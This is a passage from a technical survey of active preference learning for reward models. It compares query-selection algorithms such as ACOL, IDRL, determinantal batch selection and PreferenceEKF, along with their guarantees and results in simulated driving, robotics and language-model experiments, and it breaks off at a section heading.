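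### Adaptive Constraint Learning

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, Adaptive Constraint Learning or ACOL, tries to get close to the oracle without knowing φ. It keeps a list of the options still in doubt, which at first contains all of them, and works in rounds:

1. It divides the round's queries so that the largest uncertainty among the options in doubt becomes as small as possible.
2. It asks all of these queries and computes a confidence interval for each option, a range that contains the true discomfort with high probability.
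3. It removes the options whose whole interval lies on one side of the limit, and records those below the limit as acceptable.
4. It removes every option that is less rewarding than the best acceptable one found so far.
5. If the list is empty, it returns that best acceptable option. Otherwise it starts another round, in which the intervals will be half as wide.

This example uses the five controllers with unit noise and δ = 0.05, and assumes for simplicity that the estimates match the true values. The first round takes about 1,200 answers and gives intervals of ±0.25, which are narrow enough to show that controller A is too uncomfortable and D is acceptable. E is slower than D, so it is eliminated too, although it is still unclear whether passengers would accept it. The second round uses 2,300 answers on B and C, but the resulting intervals of ±0.125 are too wide to show whether either is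 acceptable. The third round takes 10,000 answers and narrows the intervals to ±0.0625, which settles both cases, and ACOL returns C.

The total is about 13,600 answers. Covering all five controllers in every round would have taken 32,000, and a fourth round just to classify E would have added 21,000.

The general guarantee, leaving out small rounding terms, is that ACOL returns the right option with probability at least 1 − δ after at most

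$$8\ln\!\Big(\frac{n\,k^2}{\delta^2}\Big)\ \times\ k\ \times\ \min_\lambda\,\max_{\text{all }x}\ \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2_{A^{-1}}}{(\phi^\top x)^2}$$

answers. Here n is the number of options, λ is the division of queries, and k is the number of rounds, which is log₂(1/C) rounded up. The fraction is the one from the lower bound, but the maximum now covers all options. For the five controllers it rises from 204 to 610, mostly because of E, and the whole bound comes to about 264,000 answers. That is 300 times the lower bound, while the run just described took 16 times the lower bound.

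Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a learner can't know at the start that E is irrelevant. The rest comes from loose constants. Lindner and colleagues say that ACOL matches the lower bound in the worst case, but this means only that the two grow at the same rate as problems get harder, apart from logarithmic factors, so the numbers themselves can still be far apart.

### The price of reusing answers

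ACOL discards all its answers at the end of each round, because its confidence intervals are valid only if the learner chose the queries without looking at the answers. In the example, it discards 3,500 of 13,600 answers. Suppose a learner instead keeps asking about a controller until the average looks good. It will tend to stop after a lucky streak, so the usual interval around that average will miss the true value too often. ACOL avoids this by fixing all of a round's queries in advance and using only that round's answers.

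The alternative is a wider interval that stays valid no matter how the learner chose its queries. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári published one in 2011. It is wider by a factor of about √d because it has to hold for every possible combination of the d features, not just for a short list of options. Halving an interval takes four times as many answers, so an interval √d times wider can require d times as many answers. With ten features, that would cancel out a tenfold reduction in answers from better questions.

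Lindner and colleagues used these wider intervals to build a greedy version, G-ACOL. It queries the most uncertain of the options still in doubt, keeps every answer, and checks after each one whether it can stop. It still returns the right option with the stated probability, but the guarantee on the number of answers is much weaker. Shrinking the intervals by hand makes G-ACOL much faster but removes the guarantee altogether.

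### Ten features, one of which matters

One of the test problems shows most clearly where the saving comes from. It has ten features and eleven options. Nine of the options are harmless and worthless, and each has its own feature. The last two use only the tenth feature, at strengths of 0.95 and 1.05. Their reward and discomfort both equal this strength, and the limit is 1. The right choice is therefore the option at 0.95, and the learner only needs to find out that 0.95 is within the limit and 1.05 is not.

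Both of these options are 0.05 from the limit. If we leave out the logarithmic factor that all methods share, a learner that asks only about the tenth feature needs about 1/0.05² = 400 answers with unit noise. A learner that asks about all ten features equally often needs about 4,000, because only a tenth of its questions are about the feature that matters. With 100 features, the first learner would still need 400 answers, and the second would need 40,000.

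Random selection does somewhat better here than even coverage. Two of the eleven options use the tenth feature, so a learner that picks options at random needs about 2,400 answers, six times as many as with active selection.

Unit noise is realistic for yes/no answers. In Lindner and colleagues' model, passengers accept 52.5 percent of drives that are 0.05 inside the limit, and distinguishing that rate from 50 percent takes hundreds of answers. With five-minute drives, 400 answers take 33 hours of riding and 4,000 take 333 hours.

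Lindner and colleagues ran experiments that varied the margin and the number of features, and took the median of 30 runs. Every method found the right option. ACOL stayed close to the oracle, and adding irrelevant features did not increase the number of answers it needed. Choosing questions at random or to cover the options evenly required more answers as irrelevant features were added. But the simulated answers had a noise of only 0.05, which divides every count in the formula by 400, so the experiments are better evidence for the ratios between methods than for the totals.

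In a second family of problems, the options were scattered at random over a sphere and the limit was placed where it was hard to find. ACOL again needed fewer answers in every case than covering the options evenly or selecting them at random. G-ACOL with its proper intervals did worse than ACOL, as the theory suggests. With intervals shrunk by hand, it needed orders of magnitude fewer answers and still never chose wrongly. Shrinking the intervals also helped in the driving simulation.

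That result probably depends on the low noise. With errors of 0.05, the hand-tuned interval extends about ten standard errors on each side of the estimate, so it's no surprise that it never failed. Lindner and colleagues also chose the interval's setting on the ten-feature problem, so the sphere is the fairer test. There, a simple rule with similarly tuned intervals beat G-ACOL by asking about the most rewarding option still in doubt.

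Lindner and colleagues also tried a learner that may only ask about options it already knows to be acceptable, as it would have to if real passengers were at risk. On a small problem with ten options in a row, it needed many more answers than G-ACOL. On the other problems it got stuck, because no acceptable option gave it the information it was missing about the others. Letting the learner ask about bad drives in simulation therefore greatly reduces the number of answers it needs.

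### Comparisons and optimal design

Language-model developers mostly collect pairwise comparisons, and they usually don't know the reward. Many of the methods for choosing these comparisons come from optimal experimental design, which treats a query as a measurement. According to Liu and colleagues, a comparison between two responses contributes the information

$$I(q) = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$$

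where Δφ is the difference between the two responses' features and p is the probability that the respondent picks the first. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.09 when p is 0.9, and 0.01 when p is 0.99. For the same difference in features, then, an answer that the learner could have predicted with 99 percent certainty is worth a twenty-fifth of an even choice. Two identical responses have Δφ = 0 and contribute nothing, so the formula does not have the flaw of volume removal.

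D-optimal design picks the queries whose total information matrix has the largest determinant, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region for the weights. Suppose the learner has collected 100 units of information about one weight and 1 unit about another. One more unit about the first would multiply the determinant by 1.01, while one more about the second would double it, so the learner asks about the second.

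G-optimal design instead minimizes the largest uncertainty about any option in the pool, which is the "even coverage" of Lindner and colleagues' tests. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria lead to the same division of queries when every measurement is equally noisy, and that the largest uncertainty is then exactly d. The d in the ceiling d/C² comes from this result.

The information in a comparison depends on p, and therefore on the weights the learner is trying to find. Learners use their current estimate of the weights instead, and Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how accurate this approximation is when the reward model is a deep network. They also describe designs that choose the annotator along with the comparison. In the Bradley-Terry model, doubling the parameter for how closely an annotator's choices follow the reward quadruples the information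 in a near-even comparison, so it can be worth saving such comparisons for the most careful annotators.

Random selection can require far more queries than active selection when informative pairs are rare in the pool. Suppose only one pair in a thousand differs in whether a response gives dangerous medical advice. Getting 100 answers about such pairs takes about 100,000 queries if pairs are selected at random, but only 100 if they are chosen deliberately. This gap has no upper limit, because such pairs can be arbitrarily rare.

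*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2025), by Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, presents a method that always asks about the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, list its guarantee among several that typically limit the loss from using the learned reward to about d/√T, where d is the number of features and T is the number of answers. With the 4,096 features of a mid-sized language model, and ignoring constants, reducing this bound to 0.1 would take 1.7 billion answers. The bound has to cover the worst possible pool and the worst possible preferences, so it is a poor guide to how many answers a typical project needs.

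### Which pairs are still in doubt

Zhao and Jun criticize D-optimal and G-optimal design because both depend only on how wide an interval is, not on where it lies. Suppose the learner estimates that the first response in one pair is better by 3 ± 2, and in another pair by 0.2 ± 0.5. The first interval is four times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so it already determines which response is better. The second contains zero, so a query about that pair would be more useful.

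They set the learner the task of predicting the preferred response in every pair of a pool, and proved what they describe as the first guarantee for active preference learning that depends on the particular pool and preferences. Its leading term is

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda\,\max_{z}\ \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2_{H^{-1}}}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}$$

where z is the difference in features for a pair, zᵀθ* is the true difference in reward, and H is the information from a given division of queries. This is the same kind of fraction as in Lindner and colleagues' bounds, with a tie in place of the limit. All pairs count because the learner has to get all of them right.

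Zhao and Jun also proved a lower bound, which shows that the leading term is close to the best possible unless some pairs are very one-sided. If no answer has a probability above 0.9, the term is at most 1.4 times the lower bound's main quantity. If probabilities go up to 0.99, the limit rises to 12.6 times.

The other terms are less encouraging. The algorithm starts with a warm-up that covers the pool evenly, and the formula for its length grows with the square of the number of features. Even for ten features and ten pairs, with δ = 0.05 and the most favourable noise, the formula gives more than 1.5 million answers. At the end, the algorithm has to ask every query from its main rounds a second time because the final interval is valid only for queries fixed in advance, which is also why ACOL discards its answers. The guarantee is useful for showing which pairs deserve attention, but not for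 planning how many answers to collect.

Their practical method is greedy. For each pair, it computes how far the interval would have to shrink before it no longer contained zero, which is half the interval's width minus the size of the estimated difference. It then asks about the pair with the largest value. The value is 2 − 3 = −1 for the first pair above and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the second. Zhao and Jun analysed an example in which each of d pairs tests a separate weight, and all the weights are 1 except one small weight ε. The widest-interval rule needs about d/ε² answers and the greedy rule about d + 1/ε². With ten weights and ε = 0.05, the rules need about 4,000 and 400 answers respectively, as in Lindner and colleagues' ten-feature problem.

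The goal is open to question, however. Nearly all of the 400 answers go to the pair with a reward difference of 0.05, where a mistake does almost no harm because the respondent likes the two responses almost equally. In Lindner and colleagues' problem, by contrast, a small margin separates an acceptable car from an unacceptable one. Zhao and Jun defend the goal by arguing that a reward model should be able to order all responses, not just pick the best one. That is reasonable, although a developer with a small budget might prefer to give up on the closest pairs.

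They tested the greedy method on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a public set of human comparisons between chatbot responses. Gemma 2, a small language model, turned the text into features, and only a linear layer on top learned from the answers. Each method chose pairs in batches of 50, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The greedy method predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection and four other active methods. D-optimal design did well early and then levelled off, while always choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated difference started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design levelled off because it does not use the answers it collects, but their formula for it does use the current estimate.

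In a second test, each trained reward model picked the best of eight responses for each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy method beat all five other methods at all three budgets. But some of the confidence intervals include zero, and the lead over D-optimal design was one of its smaller leads.

These tests provide little evidence about the theorem, which covers the other algorithm. Zhao and Jun tested that algorithm only on synthetic data, in a practical version that starts with 75 warm-up answers and reuses all its answers. The proof covers neither change. This version settled more pairs than the five methods it was compared with, but with budgets of 10,000 and 20,000 answers for a pool of 100 pairs. The rule that always asks about the pair closest to a tie did badly because the 40 hardest pairs all differed in nearly the same way, so its questions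 kept measuring the same thing and gave little information about the other 60.

### When the learner writes its own options

A language model can also produce new responses for people to compare during training, and learn from their answers. Li and Yan (2025) analyse this setting in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They measure regret, the total amount by which the model's score falls short of the best possible model's score over all rounds. A model's score is its average reward minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from its starting point.

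Earlier methods rely on optimism, which means treating uncertain responses as if they were as good as the data allow, so that the model tries them. Li and Yan show how this can fail, using an example with three responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. The model starts by choosing each response with equal probability, so there is a 4/9 chance that the first comparison is between bad responses. If that happens, the bad responses have not been compared with the good one, and the data still allow them to be much better. One earlier method favors responses that might be much better than a fixed baseline, which in this example is mostly the good response. Under this method, the model then produces almost only bad responses, and comparing them with each other provides no information about the good response.

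Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 0.16, the model's score stays at least half a point below the best for exp(r/β)/2 rounds, where r is the largest reward the learner's assumptions allow. If r is 1 and β is 0.02, a value in the range they report for OpenAI's InstructGPT, that is more than 10²¹ rounds.

Comparing each new response with one from a fixed reference model may not solve this problem, because if the reference is poor, the new response wins nearly every time and the answers provide little information. Li and Yan also proved a lower bound for this case, but it is milder, with a shortfall of 0.01 and a probability of 1/64.

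Their own method compares a response from the current model with one from the previous version, so the opponent improves along with the model. Its regret after T rounds grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)). For β = 0.02 this is close to √T, so the average regret per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The regret does not depend exponentially on any other quantity.

The proof covers only a fixed list of responses with no prompts, and the bound increases with the length of the list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses that are ten pieces long. The result is therefore better evidence about which responses to compare than about how many comparisons a real project would need.

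### What every guarantee assumes

These proofs use different mathematics, but they share several requirements:

- **The model has the right form.** Lindner and colleagues need a single limit on a weighted sum of features that the learner already has. Zhao and Jun need fixed weights and a known formula that turns reward differences into answers. Li and Yan need the Bradley-Terry formula and a bounded reward.
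- **Errors are independent and average out.** Asking the same question 400 times has to give 400 fresh answers. A single passenger would remember earlier answers, so the maker would need many passengers.
- **All answers reflect the same preferences.** This is hard to combine with the previous requirement, because many passengers will not share one set of weights. Liu and colleagues point out that ignoring such differences can bias the estimated reward.
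- **The options are fixed.** The learner chooses from a finite list that it knows in advance. For Lindner and colleagues, the list must also contain at least one acceptable option.
- **The learner knows certain constants.** These include the size of the noise or the largest possible reward. Zhao and Jun's warm-up also needs to know how one-sided the most one-sided pair is.

The results of Lindner and colleagues and of Zhao and Jun also require every option to be some distance from the limit, or every pair to be some distance from a tie. As that distance approaches zero, the number of answers needed grows without bound.

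A small violation of its assumptions can make a guarantee worthless. Suppose passengers in the ten-feature problem are polite and report every drive as 0.06 more comfortable than it felt. The option with a true discomfort of 1.05 then appears to have a discomfort of 0.99, just inside the limit. The learner will install it because it is also the more rewarding of the two, and further answers will only make the learner more certain of that choice.

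## Experiments with simulated respondents

The proven bounds are often too loose to predict how many answers a session will take, so researchers measure that number in experiments. The usual test replaces the person with a simulated respondent, a program with a reward function that the learner cannot see. The program either always picks the option with the higher reward or chooses at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. Because it answers instantly and for free, researchers can repeat the session with a hundred different reward functions, give every method the same respondents, and compare the reward function each method learned with the true one.

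Researchers score the result in three main ways, which can conflict. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, so it equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Log-likelihood measures how probable the learned model makes answers it was not trained on. Regret is the reward lost by acting on the learned reward function instead of the true one. Suppose a passenger is cautious, but the learned weights are those of a balanced passenger who cares about gentle braking. The alignment is only 0.41. If the maker can choose only between the gentle controller and the fast one, regret is still zero, because both types of passenger prefer the gentle one. The log-likelihood depends on the test questions, because the two types answer query C identically but query A differently.

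### Asking where reward models disagree

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained software agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the score. The simulated respondent compared clips one or two seconds long. A neural network learned a reward function from the answers while the agent learned to maximise that reward. With 700 answers, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward in every robotics task. With 1,400, they slightly outperformed them, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for the steps leading up to a success. The games were harder, and results varied between them. On Pong and BeamRider, agents trained with 3,300 simulated answers matched or came close to those trained on the true score, but on Space Invaders and Breakout they never caught up.

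An ordinary neural network gives a single reward function, not a probability distribution over many. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained three networks on different random samples of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and asked about the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) measures this disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that favour the first clip. With three models, the score is 0 if they all agree and 0.22 if they split, so it cannot rank the pairs on which they split.

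Counting votes also ignores how confident each model is. Two models that give the first clip probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 split the vote just as two that give 0.9 and 0.1 do, but the information gain is 0.0003 bits in the first case and 0.53 bits in the second.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time to see which ones mattered. In one test, they chose questions at random instead of by disagreement, with 700 simulated answers on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on the games. They averaged the results over five runs for the robotics tasks and three for the games. In some tasks, choosing questions by disagreement made the agent perform worse than choosing them at random. They call the disagreement rule a crude approximation and say they would ideally choose questions by the expected value of the information.

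Two other changes clearly did harm. The first was asking all the questions at the start of training. The learner then saw only an untrained agent's behaviour, so it captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, so its rallies went on forever. Random selection may have done so well partly because its clips came from the agent's recent behaviour. The second change was showing single frames instead of clips. In the robotics tasks, a learner that did this would have needed many more answers to reach the same result.

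Later simulations found small and uneven gains from disagreement:

- In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), it helped a simulated robot arm in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. The same paper's learner, which first trains on related tasks, matched an earlier method with a twentieth of the answers.
- *LEMUR* (2026) tested a similar rule that picks the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The gain was modest, and the amount of behaviour that each query covered mattered far more.
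- *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) varied the number of questions asked before active selection began. On a simulated running robot, disagreement beat random selection after 25, 50 or 100 initial queries, but by less after 25 and 100.

The paper explains the last result by arguing that 25 answers are too few to train models whose disagreement is informative, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward without active selection. If so, disagreement is most useful in the middle of a session. A maker who can ask only a few dozen questions might use most of them before the rule starts to work.

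### Learning only what affects the behaviour

Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a learner that ignores any part of the reward function that cannot change the final behaviour. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, and its return is the total reward it collects. Before each question, the learner, IDRL for short, goes through three steps:

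1. It draws several reward functions from its belief and finds the best policy for each, starting from the policies it found earlier to save time.
2. Among these plausibly best policies, it picks the two whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the query whose answer carries the most information about that difference.

If the two policies are π₁ and π₂, and G is the return, the score of a query is

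$$I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\ \text{answer}\mid Q\big)$$

where I is the information gain. The maximum-regret rule also starts from plausibly best behaviours, but it can only ask the respondent to compare two of them in full. IDRL can ask for other things, such as a rating of a single moment, provided that the learner can work out what the answer implies about the difference.

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the saving in questions with a robot that has four moves in which to collect food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice depends on the apple and the corn. Suppose that one route collects the apple and the other the corn, that the robot's uncertainty about the value of each food has a variance of 1, and that the person's ratings are exact. The difference in value between the routes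 then has a variance of 2. Asking about the cherry leaves it at 2, because the cherry's value cancels. Asking about the apple reduces it to 1, and then asking about the corn reduces it to 0. The robot finds the best route with these two questions, without learning whether the person likes pears. Learning the whole reward function would have taken four questions.

In a driving simulation, the learner controlled a car on a highway with one other vehicle. Lindner and colleagues drew 200 reward functions at random, planned the best drive for each, and let the learner choose its queries from all 19,900 pairs of drives. Over 30 runs, IDRL found better driving with fewer queries than the other methods, which included random selection, information gain and maximum regret. Its lead over information gain was small, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to the task's simplicity.

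The lead was much larger in a task where a robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated clips of the robot's movement, and each learner could ask only 20 questions.

| How the learner chose its 20 questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
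| IDRL, with plausible policies computed only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Information gain did no better than random selection because both spread their questions over the whole corridor. IDRL first asked about clips near the robot's starting position, then about clips further along as the robot learned to move. Its learned reward function was not necessarily more accurate overall, so a study that measured only alignment could have missed the improvement.

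Lindner and colleagues also built a neural-network version and tested it on eight standard robotics tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons. On average it learned good behaviour faster than random selection or information gain, but on a few tasks it did worse than random selection. Some of its advantage came from a larger pool of questions, since it could also ask about clips from its plausible policies.

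This planning takes a lot of computation. In the corridor, IDRL ran for about 40 hours and the other methods for two or three. With the neural network, it needed about 80 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 20 for the others. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on how much human time each answer takes. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so they could give 1,400 answers in less than two hours, and saving part of that time would not justify 60 more hours of computing. But comparing 1,400 pairs of five-minute drives would take 233 hours of riding, and a car maker would gladly run a computer for a few more days to avoid some of that.

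### Choosing which errors matter

IDRL aims for good behaviour in one environment, and Lindner and colleagues warn that its reward function may not carry over well to others. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide what the reward function has to get right. The designer supplies a measure f of how well two reward functions agree for the purpose at hand. The learner then chooses the query that maximises

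$$\sum_{a} P(a\mid Q)\ \mathbb{E}_{w,w'\mid a}\big[f(w,w')\big]$$

where a is a possible answer and w and w′ are two sets of weights drawn from the belief after that answer. The learner can stop once all plausible reward functions agree. Ellis and colleagues rearranged this formula so that the learner can compute it with weights drawn from its present belief. It does not need fresh draws for every answer it might hear, and it does not need to plan the best behaviour for each set of weights, as maximum regret does.

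The example of the three passengers shows how f affects which question the learner asks. Suppose the passenger has answered "first" to query C, so that cautious and balanced are equally likely and hurried has a probability of 0.05. Let f be 1 if two types of passenger would want the same controller and 0 otherwise. Asking C again would raise the expected agreement from 0.90 to 0.93, and asking A would raise it only to 0.91, so the learner asks C. Now let f be 1 only if the two types are identical. The expected agreement starts at 0.45. Asking A would raise it to 0.54, and asking C would raise it only to 0.47, so the learner asks A, as it would if it were maximizing information gain.

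Ellis and colleagues used three measures of agreement: whether two reward functions predict the same answers, whether they rank behaviours in the same order, and a distance called EPIC that ignores differences with no effect on the best policy. They tested these measures on an artificial problem, a simulated assistive robot that had to apply what it learned in a new setting, and a language task with real datasets. They report improvements of up to 85 percent over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to new settings, though typical improvements were presumably smaller.

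The designer's choice of f is itself an assumption. Ellis and colleagues criticise information gain for treating a weight that affects only a few behaviours as just as important as one that affects them all. This criticism is fair if the aim is to rank ordinary drives. But if one of those few behaviours is braking for a child in the road, a measure averaged over ordinary drives would lead the learner to skip the question the maker most needs answered.

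### Asking ten questions at once

Choosing queries in batches reduces waiting, but a batch tends to contain near-copies of one question. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) aim to choose ten informative queries that differ from one another. They start with 500,000 candidate queries and keep the 200 with the highest information gain. Checking every set of ten would require scoring 2 × 10¹⁶ sets, so they use a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets.

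The method first measures how similar two queries are. Each query has a list ψ of the differences in features between its two options, and the similarity of queries i and j is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert\psi_i-\psi_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

which is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The method then multiplies each similarity by the information gains of the two queries, puts the results in a matrix, and scores a set of queries by the determinant of its part of the matrix. For two queries with gains g₁ and g₂ and similarity s, the determinant is

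$$g_1^2\,g_2^2\,(1-s^2)$$

For example, two queries with gains of 0.48 bits each and a similarity of 0.95 have a score of 0.005. Replacing one of them with a query whose gain is only 0.35 bits, but whose similarity to the other is 0.3, raises the score to 0.026, five times as high. Finding the best set of ten queries is too hard, so the learner builds the set one query at a time, always adding the query that makes the determinant largest.

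Biyik and colleagues compared the determinantal method with five other ways of building a batch, using 100 random reward functions in each of five simulated tasks: driving, reaching with a robot arm, tossing an object, landing a spacecraft and swimming. The respondents never made mistakes and answered 60 questions each, or 90 for the spacecraft. The determinantal method learned fastest in every task except the spacecraft, where successive elimination was faster. Taking the ten highest-scoring queries was the slowest method overall.

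The batch methods took about three seconds per question. Choosing one question at a time took 36 seconds per question in the driving task and 146 in the swimming task, and was too slow to measure for the robot arm. Over 60 questions in the driving task, a respondent would wait 36 minutes if questions were chosen one at a time and three minutes if they were chosen in batches. The difference matters a great deal if each clip lasts a few seconds. If each question involves two five-minute drives, the longer wait adds only 6 percent to the session, and the maker might prefer to choose each question using all the earlier answers.

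The comparison also favours batches somewhat, because the one-at-a-time learner had to construct its queries by searching over all possible movements, and this search failed in the tossing and spacecraft tasks. Biyik and colleagues acknowledge that the one-at-a-time learner would need fewer questions than the batch learner if both chose from the same pool, but say that scoring the whole pool before each question would take too long. The evidence for the determinantal method comes only from simulation, since the ten people in the paper's user study answered queries chosen by successive elimination.

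### Beyond weighted sums

The batch experiments all used rewards that are weighted sums of a few features. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) shows that such rewards can be inadequate, using a robot that plays mini-golf with eight targets. A person may like the targets in any order, so a weighted sum needs many features, such as the distance to each target. A Gaussian process can represent any order using only the speed and angle of the shot. The learner chooses questions by information gain, as before, and Bıyık and colleagues report that it needed less data than several alternatives. Their choice model replaces the logistic curve with a similar one based on the normal distribution. The method's main restriction is that it needs few features to keep the computation manageable.

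Neural networks can learn from raw measurements, but tracking a belief about all their weights is computationally demanding. A small network that scores the 17 sensor readings of a simulated walking robot has about 5,400 weights. Recording how uncertain each weight is, and how the uncertainties are related, takes a matrix with 29 million entries. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the matrix to 40,000 entries with a method called PreferenceEKF.

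The learner first trains the network on eight answers and saves 200 snapshots of the weights along the way. From these it finds 200 directions in which the weights tend to move, and from then on it changes the network only along those directions. Its belief is a bell-shaped distribution over the 200 positions. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements, updates the centre μ of this distribution:

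$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + K\,(y-\hat y)$$

Here y is the answer, ŷ is the probability the learner predicted, and K determines how far the belief moves. K depends on the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steepest when the two options look equally good. An unexpected answer to a question that seemed settled therefore moves the belief only a little. This protects the learner from accidental wrong answers, but it probably also makes early mistakes harder to correct. The filter uses only the newest answer, so it never retrains on the old ones. To choose the next question, the learner draws 100 networks from its belief and computes the information gain.

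Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, twirling a pen and navigating mazes. Each learner could ask 60 questions from a pool of 150,000, and the researchers repeated every session 12 times. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out answers at least as well as the four other methods. It was about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks, and finished in 12 minutes while the slowest method took 13 hours.

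However, little of this success came from choosing good questions. Zhou and Biyik compared the active and random versions of each method using the area under the log-likelihood curve, which measures how quickly predictions improve.

| How the learner represents its uncertainty | Active score minus random score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Bell curve around the best network (Laplace) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
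| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with random parts switched off (dropout) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The active version of PreferenceEKF beat the active ensemble by 0.05 but its own random version by only 0.01, so PreferenceEKF with random questions still beat the ensemble with actively chosen ones by about 0.04. A developer in this position would gain more from a better model of uncertainty than from better questions. One likely reason for the small gain from active selection is that PreferenceEKF already predicts well after the eight starting answers, which leaves less to improve. When the learners scored questions by disagreement or entropy instead of information gain, active selection gave the two best methods no advantage.

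Better predictions did not lead to better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods gave similar results, as good as or slightly worse than training on the true reward.

### Where simulated respondents are too easy

In Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, the simulated respondent drew its answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the learner used the same formula to interpret them. Between 5 and 15 percent of the answers were wrong, but these errors also followed the formula. Such a test can show whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but not whether people answer according to the formula or what happens if they don't.

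This matters most for active selection, which relies on the choice model to tell easy questions from hard ones. Query C scored higher than A, with 0.48 bits against 0.35, because the formula predicts that all three passengers would answer C correctly 90 percent of the time. Simulated respondents built on the same formula will answer as it predicts, so C will always come out better in simulation. If real passengers found C confusing and answered it correctly only 70 percent of the time, it would yield 0.11 bits and A would be the better question.

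Respondents that never make mistakes, like those in the batch experiments, do not solve this problem, because they differ from the learner's choice model in a way that makes learning easier.

Christiano and colleagues ran their tasks with both human and simulated respondents, which gives some idea of how the two differ. In the robotics tasks, human answers ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. In most games, people did about as well as the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as the program did when it gave 40 percent fewer answers. The agent trained on human answers did not get past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because people found the short clips confusing, which would not affect a program that reads the score. But human answers sometimes worked better. In a task with a four-legged robot, people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright,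 and their answers trained it better than the simulated ones did. In a driving game, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent outperformed one trained on the real score.

Zhou and Biyik also replaced their simulated answers with crowdsourced comparisons from an earlier project. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and no active version beat its random version. The ensemble lost the advantage it had shown with simulated answers.

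They suggest that people in the crowd had different preferences, while each learner tried to fit a single reward function. This is plausible, but the test does not rule out other causes, such as careless answers or preferences that depend on something missing from the network's input. The learners could also choose only from pairs that the crowd had already compared, which may have left them few good questions. Repeating the test with one person answering all the questions for a task would show whether mixed preferences were the cause.

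## Preferences as limits or as penalties in simulated driving

In a driving experiment that also used a simulated respondent, Lindner and colleagues additionally studied what form learned preferences should take. A car maker can turn "don't get too close to other cars" into a penalty, which the planner weighs against speed, or into a constraint, which no gain in speed can outweigh. Both can produce the same driving on the road where the maker tuned them, but very different driving elsewhere.

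### The simulator and its respondent

The simulator extends the one that Sadigh and colleagues used to test volume removal. It models a three-lane highway with two cars, one driven by the controller and one following a fixed path. A drive lasts 20 time steps, and at each step the controller sets the steering and the acceleration. Nothing in the simulator is random, so a controller is a list of 20 pairs of settings. Lindner and colleagues computed a set of controllers in advance with the cross-entropy method, which draws many controllers at random, keeps the best, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats. The learner had to find the best acceptable controller in this set.

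Six rules determine the discomfort of a drive, and the learner does not know their weights.

| Rule | Discomfort for each step that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Stay on the street | 0.30 |
| Stay in the centre of a lane | 0.05 |
| Stay aligned with the street | up to 0.02 |
| Don't drive backwards | 0.50 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0.30 |
| Don't get too close to other cars | up to 1.08, less with distance |

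A drive is acceptable if its discomfort is at most 1. The learner tries a controller and hears only "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

A program, not a person, generated all of these answers. It first rescaled the discomfort of all controllers to lie between −1 and 1, with the limit at 0. A drive with rescaled discomfort c then gets the answer "unacceptable" with probability (c + 1)/2. A drive exactly at the limit therefore has a 50 percent chance of being called acceptable, and a drive at 0.2, clearly over the limit, still has a 40 percent chance.

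### One penalty, three scenarios

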